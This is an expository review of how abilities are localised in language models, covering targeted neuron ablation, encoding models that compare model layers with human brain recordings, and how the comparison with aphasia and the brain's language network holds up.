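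If neurons were matched by index, as this baseline suggests, the result is hard to interpret. Models that start from the same weights may keep some neurons in place, but models that start from different weights should share only as many as expected by chance. That number also depends on how the neurons are distributed across layers. Two models that both have most of their grammar neurons in layer 6 will share more by chance than if one has them in layer 5 and the other in layer 7. Similar languages might therefore increase the overlap by leading to similar distributions across layers, even if they don't lead to the same neurons, and a comparison with untrained models can't correct for this.

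### Which mapping suits which purpose

If the goal of pruning is a smaller and faster model, it makes sense to choose parts by place, because an engineer can delete a layer, a head or an expert and save all of its computation. Pruning scattered coordinates of the residual stream doesn't give the same saving, because all the other blocks still read and write them.

Selecting parts by their response to relevant texts works better for removing one ability. Wang and colleagues zeroed 1% of the feed-forward neurons in each layer of OLMo-3.1-32B. They chose neurons that contributed consistently on maths problems and excluded those that also ranked highly on Wikipedia text. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 56.8% on the maths benchmark used for selection and from 79.9% to 14.2% on another, but only from 84.7% to 82.7% on a test of general knowledge. It also fell from 48.6% to 39.8% on hard science questions,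 some of which may need calculation. Zeroing attention units chosen in the same way hardly affected maths, so the signature worked only in combination with the right type of component.

Such results can still mislead about what the model has lost. In Qwen3-4B, zeroing the five top-ranked feed-forward neurons for code in each layer, without the Wikipedia filter, reduced accuracy from 82.3% to 74.3% on one Python benchmark and from 83.5% to zero on another. The model still solved about three-quarters of the short programming problems in the first benchmark, so it can probably still program but may have stopped producing answers in the form that the second requires.

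Researchers need functional signatures to compare models, because component indices don't correspond between models and layer numbers correspond poorly. The same sentences and non-words can be used to find a signature in language models of any depth or width. Relative depth gives a useful first guess about where to look, at least within a family of models.

Monitoring depends on both place and function. A monitor has to read the same units every time the model runs, so it needs their location, which is only useful if those units still respond as they did when they were selected. Developers can check this by repeating the selection after each round of training. The shift that Issam and colleagues observed suggests repeating it under realistic conditions too, since a monitor set up on isolated sentences might miss the units that respond in a longer text.

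Editing a network by changing its weights also requires a location, because the editor has to choose which matrix to change. The dispute over editing facts showed that trying several layers is safer than relying on a causal effect to identify the best one. Functional signatures are more useful after the edit, when developers can check whether units associated with other abilities still respond as before.

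## Where brain and network localisation diverge

Researchers took the functional localizer from brain imaging, along with terms such as "language network" and "lesion". These terms suggest that the parts a localizer selects in a model correspond to the regions it selects in a brain. Neuroscientists test this by trying to predict recorded brain activity from a model's activations.

### Encoding models

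Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, recorded brain activity from nine epilepsy patients while they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The patients had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons. The researchers fitted encoding models to relate the recorded activity to GPT-2 XL.

1. Give the model the transcript and save its state at every word after each of its 48 blocks.
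2. Compress each saved vector to 50 numbers that keep as much as possible of the variation between words.
3. Pick an electrode, a layer and a delay, such as 300 milliseconds after a word begins. For every word, take the electrode's average signal around that moment.
4. On nine-tenths of the words, fit a linear regression that predicts the signal from the 50 numbers.
5. Predict the signal for the remaining tenth, and repeat until every word has a prediction. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual signals.
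6. Do this for every electrode, every layer and 161 delays, from two seconds before the word to two seconds after it.

Each electrode therefore has 48 × 161 = 7,728 scores, which show which layer predicts its activity best and at what delay.

Functional MRI studies, which measure changes in blood oxygen, often instead use ridge regression, the penalised regression that Li and Subramani used for their linear probes. Many papers call the resulting correlation on held-out data a brain score.

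An encoding model is like a probe with brain activity in place of labels, and it has similar limits. A good score shows that a linear function of the network's activations varies with brain activity, but not that the network and the brain compute this information in the same way, or that the network uses it.

### Layers and brain regions

Some researchers have matched a model's depth to the brain's hierarchy, which runs from sensory areas to areas that combine information over longer stretches of speech. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues reported that intermediate layers of BERT best predicted activity in the primary auditory cortex, and deeper layers in parts of the temporal, parietal and frontal cortex. *Reason to Play* (2026) reports a similar pattern in people learning to play games. In seven reasoning models, early to middle layers best predicted activity in visual regions, and later layers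 in frontal and parietal ones. But the heatmaps that show this use scores rescaled to have the same spread across layers in every region, so a rise from 0.100 to 0.101 in one region would look the same as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 in another.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, tested whether depth in a language model mirrors the brain's hierarchy. They used scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French, and fitted encoding models for 416 brain regions and all 12 layers of a multilingual BERT. If depth did mirror the hierarchy, the layer that best predicted brain activity should get deeper from sensory to higher areas in every language.

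They found no such progression. Most pairs of layers didn't differ significantly in most regions, and the regions that early layers predicted best included frontal ones in English and occipital ones, at the back of the brain, in French. The layers' activations did differ, becoming less similar the further apart the layers were. GPT-2 gave much the same result on the English data. Mistral 7B showed larger differences between layers in some places, but again no progression.

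Yang and colleagues argue that unstable choices of the best layer can't explain the disagreement between languages, because when they resampled the participants, the most frequently chosen layer matched the original choice in about 90% of regions. This check is weaker than it looks, because the resampled groups consist of the same people. A layer that came first by chance in the full group will usually come first in most resamples too. Where layers barely differ, the "best" one may be close to arbitrary. That would explain the disagreement, but it would also make a layer-to-region map largely uninformative.

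Yang and colleagues suggest that brain scores depend heavily on information that every layer preserves, such as the general meaning of each word. FastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context, predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT. Context still contributed something, since in 46 regions BERT's last layer explained variance that its initial token vectors did not, and the reverse was true in none. These regions were not concentrated in the areas that researchers usually associate with context.

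*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) examines brain recordings from people reading short passages. It finds that sentence length, sentence position and static word vectors can largely explain how well trained models predict these recordings. Untrained models had also predicted them surprisingly well, but they explained nothing beyond what sentence length and position explain.

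The scores are also low in absolute terms. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the highest average for any large-scale brain network was 0.038, or about 0.14% of the variance. Much of the remaining variance may be measurement noise, but differences between layers are hard to detect when scores are this low. The scans also took only one image every two seconds, and the analysis averaged activity over whole regions, so smaller or faster differences between layers could have gone unnoticed.

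A more consistent finding is that middle layers predict brain activity best. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) credits Toneva and Wehbe with first showing this and describes repeated replications, and *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) reports the same for most of its models. The reason is uncertain. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), a language model's layers tend to predict better when their activations have a higher intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. Yang and colleagues found no such relationship, but they averaged over all regions with significant scores. This could have diluted the relationship, which the other study found to be strongest in the best-predicted parts of the brain.

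Whatever explains the middle layers' advantage, if the same layers do best for almost every brain region, a layer's depth can't be used to pick out a particular region.

### Layers and moments

The evidence is better that layers correspond to moments in time. Goldstein and colleagues looked at the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, a region long associated with language. Early layers of GPT-2 XL predicted its activity best around the start of a word, and later layers did so later. The correlation between layer number and the delay with the best score was 0.85. It was 0.92 and 0.93 in two areas of the temporal lobe, but the middle part of the superior temporal gyrus, near the auditory cortex, showed no such order. In the temporal pole, the peak moved by more than half a second, from about 100 milliseconds before the word began to about 400 milliseconds after. (A peak before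 the word may reflect anticipation, or information about earlier words that is still present in the vectors.)

The reported p-values, some below one in a trillion, overstate the evidence because they were calculated as if the 48 layers were independent. Each block adds to a running sum, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and are likely to peak at similar times. A control experiment by Goldstein and colleagues is more convincing. They created artificial layers by mixing the first and last layers in varying proportions, and the real layers followed the timing significantly more closely. The order therefore doesn't come only from a gradual shift between two representations. Llama 2 gave similar results.

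Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, looked for the same order with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They ran the regression in the opposite direction, predicting the model's activations from brain activity, and used nine layers from each model. The correlation between depth and peak time, averaged over nine models, was 0.99. The order is therefore very regular, but this correlation doesn't measure how well brain activity predicts the activations.

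The order depended on training, model size and context length. Untrained models didn't show it. In the Pythia family, the correlation was 0.44 and not significant at 14 million parameters, but 0.96 at 12 billion. In Llama 3.2 3B, it rose from 0.19 with no context to 0.93 with 1,000 words. The data came from only three people, who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks, so the study provides little evidence about variation between listeners.

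These results are compatible with the failure to match layers to regions. If the sequence of layers corresponds to half a second of activity within one area, a scanner that takes an image every two seconds will blur that sequence together. Yang and colleagues also gave their models only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, and relied mainly on BERT, which reads a sentence in both directions. Raugel and colleagues found a much weaker temporal order in models of that type.

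A layer is not much like a brain area. A transformer block runs once for each token and passes its result on, whereas a brain area can stay active for hundreds of milliseconds while it exchanges signals with other areas in both directions. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a model's layers may correspond to local connections inside one area, and that a network that repeats its computation over time might be a better model of the brain. They mention universal transformers, a family that includes MoEUT and reuses the same weights at successive layers. So even if a model represents syntax at layer 10, a researcher could infer at most roughly when similar information might appear in the brain, not where.

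### Whether the selected units match the brain better

Encoding models can also test the units that a localizer selects. For ten models, AlKhamissi and colleagues predicted activity in the human language network from the most language-selective units and, separately, from the same number of random units. One dataset came from 15 people reading short passages, and the other from five people reading 1,000 separate six-word sentences. The table gives the p-value for the difference between selected and random units. The unit counts are for a model with 131,072 units.

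| Share of units | Number of units | p, short passages | p, separate sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03125% | 40 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 0.0625% | 81 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| 0.125% | 163 | 0.138 | Under 0.001 |
| 0.25% | 327 | 0.548 | 0.013 |
| 0.5% | 655 | 0.195 | 0.169 |
| 1% | 1,310 | 0.084 | 0.458 |

The selected units had a significant advantage only in small sets. At 1%, the size used in the main ablation experiments, there was no significant difference on either dataset.

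One would expect this if the relevant information is spread widely through the residual stream. Forty random coordinates may miss much of it, but a regression can probably recover most of it from 1,310 random coordinates. The selected units may also duplicate each other, since the same coordinate can qualify after several blocks, which would reduce their advantage as the set grows. The localizer therefore finds an efficient source of information about brain activity, but other units contain the same information. The selected and random sets differed far more clearly in the effect of removing 1% of units than in how well they predicted brain activity.

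Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, combined ablation with brain prediction in six models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, using the same recordings of *The Little Prince* as Yang and colleagues. After fine-tuning each model on English, Chinese and French, they scored every weight by multiplying it by its gradient. They then set weights, rather than units, to zero, choosing either the top 1% of weights that mattered in all three languages, which they call the core, or the top 1% that mattered mainly in one language.

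Removing the core lowered the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60.32% on average, but it also left the models unable to predict text. The perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Choosing tokens at random from its vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 150,000. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of brain prediction could simply reflect this general damage, and propose comparing lesions that harm the model's language ability equally.

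They argue that general damage is less likely to be the whole explanation because random ablation did less harm and the losses were greatest in the brain's language areas. But intact models also predict those areas best, so damage that reduced every score by the same proportion would also cause the largest losses there. If every score fell by 60%, a location with a score of 0.10 would lose 0.06, while one with a score of 0.02 would lose only 0.012.

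The language-specific lesions are more informative because they left the models working. In Mistral-8B, the study's example, removing English weights worsened predictions of brain activity more for English speakers than for the other groups, and the same pattern held for French and Chinese. However, each group heard the story only in its native language. Removing English weights makes the model worse at processing the English text, which could produce the effect whether or not English speakers' brains process language differently from those of the other groups. Cui and colleagues suggest testing bilinguals, which would help separate the listener's language from the language of the text.

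*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that removing a model's alignment with brain activity lowers its linguistic competence. Together with the lesion study, this suggests that brain prediction and language ability depend on some of the same information, but it doesn't show that the information has a particular location in the model.

### What position adds

Neurons in the brain have physical neighbours, and long connections between them use energy and take time to carry signals. Neither is true of neurons within a transformer layer, which can be reordered without changing the output, so their order has no functional meaning.

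Brain imaging depends on neurons with similar functions being close together. The voxels in the scans of *The Little Prince* were almost 4 millimetres on each side, enough to hold at least hundreds of thousands of neurons. Suppose one neuron in ten responds twice as strongly to sentences as to non-words, and the others respond equally to both. If the selective neurons are evenly scattered, every voxel responds 10% more to sentences and no region stands out. If they are clustered, one voxel in ten responds twice as strongly to sentences while the rest show no difference, and the cluster looks like a language region.

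A localizer for language models examines each unit separately, so it can find scattered units as easily as clustered ones. This makes it more sensitive than a brain scan. But when neighbouring voxels in a scan all respond to sentences, their agreement is evidence that the response isn't noise, and 1,310 units scattered over 32 blocks don't provide that evidence.

To see what position contributes, researchers can train a network whose neurons have locations. Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, did this with a small spiking network, in which neurons communicate through brief pulses as they do in the brain. The task was to classify recordings of spoken digits. Each neuron had a position on a plane, and the time a pulse took to travel between two neurons was the distance between them:

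$$d_{ji} = \sqrt{(x_i - x_j)^2 + (y_i - y_j)^2}$$

Training adjusted the neurons' positions as well as the strengths of their connections. Moving one neuron closer to another shortened the delay between them, but also changed its delays to all the others. For a network of 128 neurons, positions require 256 numbers, whereas a separate delay for every pair would require 16,384.

Neurons with similar inputs ended up near each other, although nothing in the training directly rewarded this. A neuron's input weights accurately predicted its position, and inputs for similar sound frequencies connected most strongly to neurons in the same area. When training also penalised long connections, the network divided into more distinct modules as the penalty increased.

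Networks with positions classified about as well as ones that learned each delay separately. Stronger penalties on connections lowered accuracy, but this also happened in networks without positions.

Some of the structure didn't depend on space. On one measure of clustering that uses only the connections, networks without positions scored higher than those with a penalty on long connections. The effect of removing neurons did not differ significantly between networks with and without positions. So giving neurons positions can bring related ones together, which would make them visible to a scanner, without making the network easier or harder to damage.

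This was a small network with one hidden layer, so the result may not carry over to language models. Researchers could give a language model's units positions too, for example by placing each layer on a grid and penalising neighbours that respond differently. Clusters would then be unsurprising, because the penalty is designed to produce them. It would be more interesting to test whether, compared with an ordinary model, the localizer finds more selective units or removing them has a more specific effect.

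### Losing language and keeping thought

Brain damage provides some of the best evidence that language has its own regions. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite studies of people with aphasia, a loss of language, whose damage is confined to the language areas. These people have severely impaired language, but their arithmetic, general reasoning and understanding of other people's beliefs remain largely intact. One of these studies, by Varley and Siegal (2000), describes a patient who had lost the use of grammar but could still reason about causes and what others believe.

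By contrast, a language model without its top 1% of language units fails at any task presented in words. But the model differs from a patient with aphasia in how problems reach it, as well as in its internal organisation. Researchers can give the patient a problem in pictures, gestures or numerals, while a text model receives every problem as tokens that pass through the same residual stream. The ablation experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that can no longer reason from one whose reasoning machinery is intact but never receives the problem. A fairer test would remove the language units from a model that also accepts images and show it the problem as a picture. A simpler test would use sums written in symbols, since the language units respond less to arithmetic than to sentences.

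The damage also differs. A stroke destroys tissue in one place, whereas zeroing 1% of the residual stream's coordinates removes part of every token's representation at many layers. The patient's brain may also have had months to reorganise before the tests, while a model can compensate only through self-repair during the run.

A more selective ablation gives a result closer to aphasia. When Han and colleagues removed 0.1% of feed-forward neurons, chosen for their effect on a language task, the models made grammatical errors but kept most of their reasoning ability. The complete collapse that AlKhamissi and colleagues observed may therefore be due more to which units they removed, and how, than to a basic difference between models and brains. Han's models could evidently still read the questions, however, so their loss was much milder than severe aphasia.

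### Exact interventions on uncertain units

Hanna and colleagues point out that causal evidence of this kind is hard to obtain in people. Researchers have to rely on accidental brain damage or on magnetic stimulation through the skull, which affects a large area. Optogenetics, which uses light to control chosen neurons, is more precise, but researchers use it only in animals. Even recording is limited, because doctors decide where the electrodes go. Of the 1,339 electrodes in the patients studied by Goldstein and colleagues, only 93 provided data for the four language areas.

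A researcher can change any unit in a language model by any amount, rerun the same input and then undo the change. This removes much of the uncertainty about what the intervention did, but not about how to interpret the result.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues shows how the choice of settings can make the results of exact interventions misleading. They added a direction for a concept such as "Paris" to the residual stream of five Qwen3 models and checked whether this specifically made words related to the concept more likely. When they used the same relative depth and strength for every model, the share of concepts that passed was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 from the smallest model to the largest. The apparent decline in larger models came from these settings. When they used more concepts and chose the layer and strength for each model on separate data, the shares were 0.71, 1.00,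 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75.

Researchers can control single neurons in a network, which neuroscientists can't do in people, so they can also make the mistake of intervening on the wrong kind of unit. Wu and colleagues found that forcing the single neuron most selective for a concept to stay active spoiled the text without introducing the concept, while intervening along a direction spread over many coordinates did introduce it.

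### People and training runs

Localizers exist because the positions of functional areas vary between brains. But brains share a common plan, so researchers know roughly where to look in a new person. One person's face area may be a centimetre away from where it is in someone else, but it won't be at the opposite end of the brain.

Two training runs of the same model share an architecture, but few neurons in one have a counterpart in the other, and those few may have different indices. An anatomical search area such as neurons 1 to 400 of a layer would therefore be useless in the next run.

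It is also less clear in networks than in brains what counts as a separate individual. The 18 models in the localizer study include several pairs in which one model is the other after further training to follow instructions. AlKhamissi and colleagues observed that language units were distributed similarly across layers in both versions. Since the second version starts with the weights of the first, this is more like finding the same region in two scans of one person than in two people.

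Models from different families have the opposite problem, because they differ in size, training data and design at once. Even the Qwen3 models that Wu and colleagues compared are separate training runs, so a difference between the small and large ones may not be due to size. The closest counterpart to a group of human participants would be many runs of one design, with different starting weights and perhaps different samples of text. Testing ten models from different families can show that an effect is widespread, but not how much it would vary if one developer trained the same model again.

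### The dispute over the brain's language network

Neuroscientists disagree about the brain's language network, although comparisons with the brain often treat it as settled. Hanna and colleagues summarise the case that Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev made for it in 2024. The network responds much more to language than to mathematics, music or computer code. It responds whether people are hearing, reading or producing language, and in similar places across many languages. It is separate from the regions for perception, movement, demanding tasks and thinking about other minds. Within the network, they argue, no region handles only grammar or only word meaning.

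The last claim conflicts with an older view that some researchers still support. The review *Linguistics and human brain* assigns building syntax mainly to Broca's area and word meanings to temporal regions.

Other critics reject more of the account. According to Hanna and colleagues, Murphy and Woolnough (2024) object that the case relies too heavily on selective responses in functional MRI, and Forkel and Hagoort (2024) question whether one can separate the form of language from its use at all.

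The timing results suggest one reason for caution about functional MRI. If an area goes through different steps within half a second, it could process grammar at one moment and meaning at another. A scanner that takes an image every two seconds would record a similar response to both, so the area would look undifferentiated. The evidence from aphasia that the network is separate from reasoning doesn't depend on scanning speed, so this objection mainly affects the claim that the network is uniform.

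The size of the network also depends on what people hear. Yang and colleagues predicted activity far beyond the usual language areas, including in regions that support memory and below the cortex. People have to remember characters and events to follow a story, but much less so to understand the isolated sentences in a localizer. Both results can be right, but a researcher comparing a model with "the language network" has to decide which version of the network to use.

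The dispute affects how models should be judged. Mahowald and colleagues proposed in 2024 that language models might reason better if they separated the form of language from its use, as they believe the brain does. Hanna and colleagues found little sign of a common grammar module in the models they tested. This is a real difference from the brain if Fedorenko and her co-authors are right, but it may be smaller than it appears if the brain's language areas contain many separate processes that functional MRI can't distinguish.
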